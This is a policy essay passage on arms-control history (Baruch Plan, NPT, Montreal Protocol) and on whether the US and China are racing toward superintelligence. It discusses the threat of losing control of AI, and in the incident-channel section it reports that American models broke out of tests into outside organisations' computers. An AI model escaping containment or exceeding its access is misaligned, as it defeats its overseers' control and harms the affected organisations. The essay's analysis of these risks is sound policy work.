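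Ownership had a practical advantage over inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. But the authority would build its plants in many countries, and a government could seize those on its own soil. Baruch thought such a government might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift penalties that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto.

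According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the officials and scientists who drafted an earlier version of the plan thought such penalties were unworkable. They saw international control as a way to get warning. If a country seized a plant, the others would have about a year to defeat it with conventional weapons.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss how to verify compliance. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a system of control was working.

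Both governments had reasons to insist on their own order of steps. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Soviet leaders saw the American order as a way to prolong the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to admit foreign inspectors early, while the United States never specified when it would destroy its bombs. When Soviet delegates asked what would guarantee the destruction, the Americans answered only that it would follow once the safeguards protected everyone.

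A schedule of small, matched steps might have made it less risky to go first. The Americans proposed to proceed by stages, but they never said what they would give up at each stage. In December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

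A different order might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 he agreed to add a call for international inspection to the Soviet proposals, but only after Soviet officials warned that their position looked weak without one. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

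Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not either. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, the two countries were in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If he wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs, they may have been in an assurance game with no trust. Gromyko's remark and Stalin's conduct are consistent with both. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the earlier version, thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that he also faulted the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly.

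The plan also depended on uranium being rare enough for one authority to control. That seemed true in 1946, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took on the narrower job of checking what states do with their nuclear material.

### Kennedy's forecast

After the Baruch Plan failed, many people expected the bomb to spread quickly. President John F. Kennedy told reporters on 21 March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that a later president might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons (HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*, 1963).

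By 1975 at most seven states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never admitted having them, and India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful. Today nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast was conditional. He said the number would grow "unless we are successful". That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. A warning that persuades people to act should not come true, so the low number today does not by itself prove that Kennedy misjudged the danger. But he had made a similar prediction in 1960, citing indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear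 Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China tested its first bomb in 1964 and became only the fifth country to do so. People who make such forecasts tend to assume that a country able to build a weapon will decide to build one. Several dozen countries could probably make a bomb now if they were determined to, and nearly all of them have chosen not to.

### Why most states did without

The formal basis of restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work. In exchange, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

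The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never depended on every state giving up nuclear weapons. More than 180 states have agreed not to acquire them, while five members openly keep them and four states outside the treaty also have them. This is hard to reconcile with the version of the race argument in which a single holdout makes restraint fail for everyone.

Much of the reason more states did not build nuclear weapons is that many could rely on an ally's. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build them and hostile nuclear neighbours, but they also had American promises of protection. The American promise to South Korea seemed to weaken when the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee then began a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States threatened to end the alliance and pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant that could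 have produced plutonium. Park gave way because South Korea would have lost more protection by building the bomb than it would have gained.

Other states decided that nuclear weapons were not worth having. Sweden did research on a bomb for years, but its armed forces came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons, and its leaders feared that a small arsenal would make the country a target. Argentina and Brazil, rivals whose nuclear programmes had raised suspicion, ended the rivalry in 1991 by agreeing to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the threats on its borders receded and its white minority government prepared to give up power.

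Most of these countries had an ally, inspectors and foreign suppliers all at once, so it is difficult to say how much each influence contributed. Alliances probably did the most where the danger was greatest, because inspections and export rules can delay a frightened government but do not reassure it. This makes the nuclear case an awkward model for universal restraint. An American guarantee works only because America kept its arsenal, much as Vinge had warned that relinquishment might need an enforcer who gives up nothing.

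Weaker promises have a poor record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States assured it in 1994 that they would respect its borders. It may never have had full control of those weapons, and keeping them would have been costly. But governments now deciding whether to trust such assurances know that Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

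### The four exceptions and their rivals

Safeguards and supplier limits failed in different ways in the four states that acquired weapons outside the NPT. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which began in 1953, gave countries nuclear help in return for a promise not to build weapons, but Summerscales notes that several recipients later built them anyway. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded to the test by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment.

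Pakistan evaded those restrictions. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took uranium centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts from companies across Europe. The United States could have applied more pressure, but in the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Israel built its weapons in the 1960s with French assistance. American governments objected at first, then tolerated the arsenal as long as Israel did not announce it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, violated it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 despite sanctions. All four governments believed that their survival or their standing against an enemy was at stake, and none had an ally it was willing to rely on for protection.

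Nuclear weapons spread from state to state along particular rivalries. The United States began its programme because it feared Germany. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 to match the United States, and China tested one in 1964 after American nuclear threats and a quarrel with Moscow. India lost a border war to China in 1962 and tested in 1974. Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971 and, in 1998, responded to new Indian tests with its own within weeks. This chain took more than half a century, and no other South Asian state has followed Pakistan.

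Elsewhere, a country's rivals did not follow it in building nuclear weapons. Japan and Taiwan did not match China, although Taiwan tried until American pressure stopped it. Israel's neighbours had strong reasons to want a bomb, but Egypt never built one, and Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. If governments had only counted defectors, as states in a threshold cascade do, North Korea's test should have moved countries everywhere closer to the bomb. It mattered mainly to South Korea and Japan, and both stayed under American protection. Polls now regularly show that about 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, so South Korea may still build them if the American guarantee loses credibility.

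### After New START

Restraint has held up much better among states without nuclear weapons than among the largest nuclear powers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's central limits temporarily, but Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A few days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. No treaty has replaced New START. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

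Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

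That difference has revived the 1946 argument about who goes first. Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether America will give up 2,000 of its own. China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the two larger powers make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed that Xi's statement before the summit left out that condition. The omission might mean China is more open to negotiating, or it might mean nothing.

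The end of the limits has not yet produced a visible surge in warheads. But it shows that a treaty between rivals can lapse just because one side wants different terms, even if neither side cheats.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

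Countries could free ride on one another's cuts, and production could move to countries outside the treaty. Three parts of the Protocol addressed these problems:

- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped selling CFCs to non-members too, and stopped buying refrigerators and other products that contained them.
- The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it.
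- Developing countries that used little received ten extra years. From 1990 a fund financed by rich countries also paid their additional costs.

Barrett argues that the trade limits turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. Without the limits, a country does best by staying out, however many others join. The limits make staying out less attractive as membership grows. Suppose a country saves 4 units by continuing to use CFCs and loses 1 unit for every tenth of the world market that members close to it. If members account for a fifth of the market, the country loses only 2 units and stays out. Once they account for more than two-fifths, it loses more than 4 units and does better to join.

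Under the ratification rule, a government that ratified early took on no obligations until members accounted for two-thirds of consumption, so it did not have to worry about acting alone. South Korea, which had invested in making CFCs and exported goods that used them, joined in 1992 because it could not afford to lose its export markets.

A threat to restrict trade is often hard to believe, because carrying it out also hurts the country that makes it. But members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to carry out theirs, because if they had kept buying from non-members, factories would have moved abroad and undone the cuts. Because nearly every country joined, members seldom had to use the restrictions.

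The fund was for countries that the threat alone would not persuade to join. China and India planned to give hundreds of millions of people refrigerators and had large home markets, so they could hold out longer. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

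### The return of CFC-11

The most serious known case of cheating on the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, and the gas's concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old foam and equipment leaked less. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that global emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

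Atmospheric monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined these readings with computer models of the wind, and in May 2019 traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because too few stations monitored other parts of the world.

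The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year, and emissions from eastern China were back to roughly their pre-2013 level. No other member used the episode as a reason to resume production.

The cheating was easier to deal with than a secret weapons programme would have been. Companies, not the Chinese state, seem to have been responsible, so Beijing could enforce the treaty without giving up a policy of its own. The gas also drifted across the border, so foreign scientists could measure it without access to Chinese factories. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the first published evidence of it. That did little lasting harm to the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but the same delay could be disastrous with a technology that gives the cheat a decisive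 lead.

### When the prize is larger

Critics of the ozone precedent say that CFCs were easy to give up. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing them down would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries did the same. Even if the United States acted alone, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. On those figures, the United States, the largest consumer, was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies that made CFCs could also expect to sell the replacements.

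The objection is mostly right, but the substitutes were less inevitable than it implies. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s because it saw no market for a more expensive gas. It resumed the search when regulation began to look likely. The treaty created the demand that made substitutes cheap. It could do so because people wanted cold food and insulated walls and did not care which gas provided them.

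A military advantage is different because its value lies in the rival not having it. Trade penalties can still work, but they have to grow with the value of the advantage. In Gan's baseline, advancing alone beats mutual restraint by 0.7, so any larger penalty would remove the incentive to break an agreement. Doubling the value of strategic control from 4 to 8, with nothing else changed, triples that threshold to 2.1. Exclusion is also a weak threat against a country that makes up a large part of the market. Members of the Protocol could shut South Korea out of the American, European and Japanese markets, but no group of countries could have done anything comparable to the United States.

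The Protocol's design therefore suits research such as mirror life, which offers little strategic advantage and where most laboratories depend on foreign funds, journals and suppliers. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for a technology that promises power over rivals, and efforts to restrain them worked better with followers than with leaders. Governments persuaded many states capable of building the bomb to do without it by offering them protection as a substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union had nobody to protect them, and each kept building until it had tens of thousands of warheads.

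## Whether the United States and China are in such a race over AI

The United States and China are the leaders in frontier AI that have no stronger ally to protect them. For them, Bessent's argument depends on the premises set out at the start: that the technology will arrive if somebody capable keeps working on it, that somebody will keep working on it, and that whoever does will gain an advantage or endanger everyone.

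Premise 1 is probably true. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts collectively gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who cite the survey in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect this within a decade. Sceptics reply that new inventions still have to go through procurement and production, which is a reason to expect slower effects but does not show that the technology will never arrive.

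Premise 2 is true in a loose sense. In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, and the people running several of them dismissed concerns about safety. Hardly any of those projects could train a frontier model today, because they lack the chips. So for now the premise is a forecast about two governments and the companies under their jurisdiction. That may change if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

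The real disputes are over premise 3, and over what China would do if it had a choice.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman), so the United States had to build it before China did. Later that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

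The claim that a lead would be decisive depends on AI doing AI research. Once a leader's systems do most of the work of designing their successors, its progress speeds up and a steady lead starts to grow. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless the world agrees to slow down. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Supporters of racing fear that the leader could use those months to locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. If the follower lost its ability to retaliate, it would gain little by catching up six months later.

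How far behind China is depends on what one measures. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them have, because China was trying to develop its own chips, an effort in which he thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He was defending his government's chip policy, so he had a reason to make the gap sound wide. China's released models are months behind America's. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power (Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the gap.

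China's shortage of chips could hurt it more as machines take over AI research. A country with a fifth of the computing power could run roughly a fifth as many automated researchers, so a lag of a few months might grow. A supporter of racing can therefore believe both that China is close and that a lead would last.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the danger of AI was a reason to move fast. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" some months of it to make its AI safe without being overtaken. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because in it only a close race forces the leader to drop its precautions.

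The case for staying ahead does not depend on superintelligence either. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. On that view, a lag is harmful for as long as it lasts, whether or not anyone ever wins the race.

### Why the same assumptions count against racing

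In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the strongest version of this case for the sake of argument. They assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that governments understand this, and that governments put their own survival first. They then ask what a race would be like under these assumptions.

They argue that AI could give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved in a sudden leap. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own and keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy an enemy's city is not at that enemy's mercy. Anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage is therefore expecting a sudden leap that neutralizes the nuclear forces of China and Russia.

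The Chinese and Russian governments would expect it too. If an American project were about to neutralise China's deterrent, Chinese leaders might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. They could use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, but would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

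They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. America might hide its project, but satellites can see large data centres, and analysts can follow electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had months to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't remove the problem. If Chinese spies can copy the American model, America loses its lead, and if they can't, an attack is China's main remaining option.

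Even if the United States builds superintelligence first, it must then control the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage implies a greater danger of losing control, because an AI able to overpower a foreign superpower could also overpower the country that built it. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive also leaves little time to test controls, and methods that worked on one generation may fail on a much more capable one. Competition adds to the danger by drawing researchers and chips away from safety. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely AI is to escape control in general.

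If the United States won the race, whoever controlled the AI system, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over Beijing. This would make a coup much easier. The country could then lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect from Chinese power, especially if it had built the system quickly and in secret.

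Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that each state would rather stop than race if the other does too. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the other. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. The assurance game built from Gan's formulas required a confidence of two-thirds.

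The result depends almost entirely on the payoffs, though, and Katzke and Futerman's second example favours building. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too, a much higher threshold than the earlier 11 per cent.

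The gap between the examples comes from how many dangers each includes. The 10 per cent covers only loss of control. If going ahead also carried a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the combined risk would be about 24 per cent, and holding back would be the better choice even with a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence. So the argument is much stronger if a race would risk war between nuclear powers.

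Rendall and colleagues are less sure that it would. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of runaway self-improvement in a rival's AI might lead a government to take that risk again. Governments that half believe in superintelligence could be the most dangerous, because they would be convinced enough to race but slow to notice how their own project looks to their rival.

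Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states want only to survive is easier to dispute. Such states would gain nothing from dominating a rival that has stopped, so they would have no reason to cheat. But a government that also wants to win may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei, who looked forward in his essay to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and Trump, in his slogan, both expressed goals other than survival.

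### Being overtaken and misjudging who is ahead

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The last two also appear in *The Manhattan Trap*. The danger of being overtaken is simpler, and supporters of racing tend to overlook it. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. If American policy turned an ordinary technological rivalry into an all-out contest, China might put far more into it than it does now and win.

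They add that war could also start because governments misjudge each other's strength in AI. Governments can count missiles and aircraft by satellite, but nobody can count AI capability, and the benchmarks researchers use instead are often imprecise or misleading. Two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might already have lost control of its networks to hackers without knowing it. A country that fears a sudden strike may also be tempted to let software decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, which adds to the risk. The Soviet Union partly did this with its "dead hand" system. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the United States and China could already go to war.

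Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. For his plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety. They argue that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival.

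This weakens Aschenbrenner's case without refuting it. A country with a lead has options that a country in a close race lacks. But a government that has spent years telling voters that any slowdown helps China will find it hard to announce one. The argument therefore needs evidence that the leading country would use its lead to pause, and nobody has offered much.

### Whether there is a finish line

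Other critics, like Scott Alexander with his comparison to stealth bombers, think the race has no real prize. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that technologies such as electricity change the balance of power as they spread through whole economies, so the country that uses a technology most widely can gain more than the one that invented it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

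If these critics are right, a country can tolerate falling behind, and premise 3 is false, at least where it concerns a rival's advantage. If they are wrong because AI improves in a sudden leap, the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe apply in full. This seems to refute the case for racing completely, since a lead is either not decisive or too dangerous to seek.

However, racing for an intermediate advantage is neither pointless nor obviously self-defeating. A country with a year's lead in hacking could steal its rival's secrets and get inside its power grid without touching its nuclear deterrent. Such a lead would be valuable and might last long enough to use, and the rival would probably not start a war over it. Bessent's remark about Chinese models and cyberattacks describes roughly this kind of advantage.

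But the prize in the middle is smaller. In Gan's formulas, a small enough prize makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A government can also stay ahead in hacking, commerce or weapons without trying to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted in 2024 that American policy still aimed mainly for a general technological advantage over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. These aims are harder to separate now that AI companies train their commercial products and their most powerful general models in the same data centres.

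### What China wants

Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they mean to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work on the rhetoric of the race they rely on, concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington thinks regulation would help China. American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington decided to let China buy H200 chips.

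Published Chinese policy mostly fits this picture. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the ambitious goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but did not mention superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely industry, consumers and public services should use AI, as one would expect from a government that agreed with Ding and Dafoe. China has also spent four years building what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, with compulsory registration and testing of models. The early rules were mainly about protecting the government's control of information, so they are poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, but they show that Beijing will put conditions on its own companies during a competition.

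Sheehan nevertheless describes an "accelerating race" in which, he writes, each government sees AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. Some Chinese companies are also open about their ambitions. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called artificial general intelligence a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Chinese government's public silence is weak evidence of its intentions, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A frontier AI project would be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, but a government could easily hide its purpose.

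The slow sales of the H200 in China are consistent with either reading. A government that believed the winner would take everything within a few years would presumably buy every good chip it could get, so China's preference for its own inferior chips suggests that it is planning for a longer contest. But Beijing may instead expect a decisive struggle and not want to enter it dependent on an American supplier.

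Part of the disagreement is about the word "race". Sheehan means that two rivals are each trying to build the most capable AI, which is plainly true. Rendall and colleagues mean a sprint for superintelligence to dominate the other side, and the evidence that China has joined one is thin. Sheehan's kind of race partly supports premise 2, because if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would carry on for commercial reasons, whatever Xi Jinping thinks about superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence of what China would do if the United States offered to stop together with China, because no American government has made that offer.

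Belief in a race could also cause one, just as hunters in Jervis's stag hunt may abandon the hunt because they doubt each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American claim that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in July, asked for the tools to slow down but not for a pause. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published their Plan A the same month, were among those who wanted an actual limit on development. The employees' request is compatible with believing that America can't safely pause today, since a government that expects China to cheat could still want a way to detect it.

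Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and their governments then agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. According to China's commerce ministry, the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Just before Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

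After the visit of 23 to 25 September, both governments announced the narrower cooperation: a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout and places it seventh.

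Neither government explained what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, did not want anyone to expect more. He wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

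Even a vague channel could be useful. If an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese company's computers, as American models had broken into outside organisations before July, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident, though this would help only if they were believed. Such a channel addresses the misjudgements that worry Rendall and colleagues, but it does not change the payoffs from racing, because a state that reports its accidents can keep developing AI as fast as it likes.

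Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

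If that is what they agreed, it goes further than the understanding between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the specific version comes from Bessent, while the Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. A rule about who gives the order to fire would also leave both countries free to develop the weapons.

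In 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and, according to the American account, a principle about military decisions. They did not agree to slow down or to limit the size of models or computing power. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

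### Safety in parallel

Sheehan had argued in July that binding, enforceable agreements were probably out of reach, and that the two countries should first aim for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country adopts safety measures for its own security, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or wait for it. The most important decisions are made within each country, and the talks are meant to improve those decisions.

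The talks would do this by letting each side share some of what it has learned. American researchers have more experience of testing whether a model can help to design a pathogen or escape human control, while Chinese officials have more of running a system of registration and technical standards. Some exchanges would be risky, since a good test for a dangerous ability can come close to showing how to produce it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. One that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Such sharing has a Cold War precedent. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet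 launch would have been an American disaster too.

The talks would also show each side how seriously the other takes the danger. Without any information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other is sacrificing safety for speed. Officials can lie about their intentions, but Sheehan thinks it is hard to fake understanding over a long technical conversation, and that people who have worked on a problem can usually tell whether their counterparts have. The talks might therefore weaken one of the fears that drive the security dilemma, although they would not prove that China will act on what it knows.

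The race argument doesn't apply to this approach, because a state benefits from such a measure even if others hold out. But the approach may also make racing more attractive. In the assurance game described earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 whether one state races or both do. If safety work halves that to 0.2, two states that race get 1.6 each instead of 1.0. But a state that races alone now gets 3.2, which is more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The safety work therefore helps two states that were going to race anyway, but gives states that might have agreed to stop a reason to cheat. The United States and China look much more like states that were going to race anyway, since no agreement to stop is in sight.

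Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. He also says the talks must not become a place where China offers more safety in return for more American chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only that exchange, he thinks the Americans should walk away. The first session nevertheless took place inside the trade negotiations, where each side is used to asking for something in return.

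## How long a pause can last and how fast cheating must be caught

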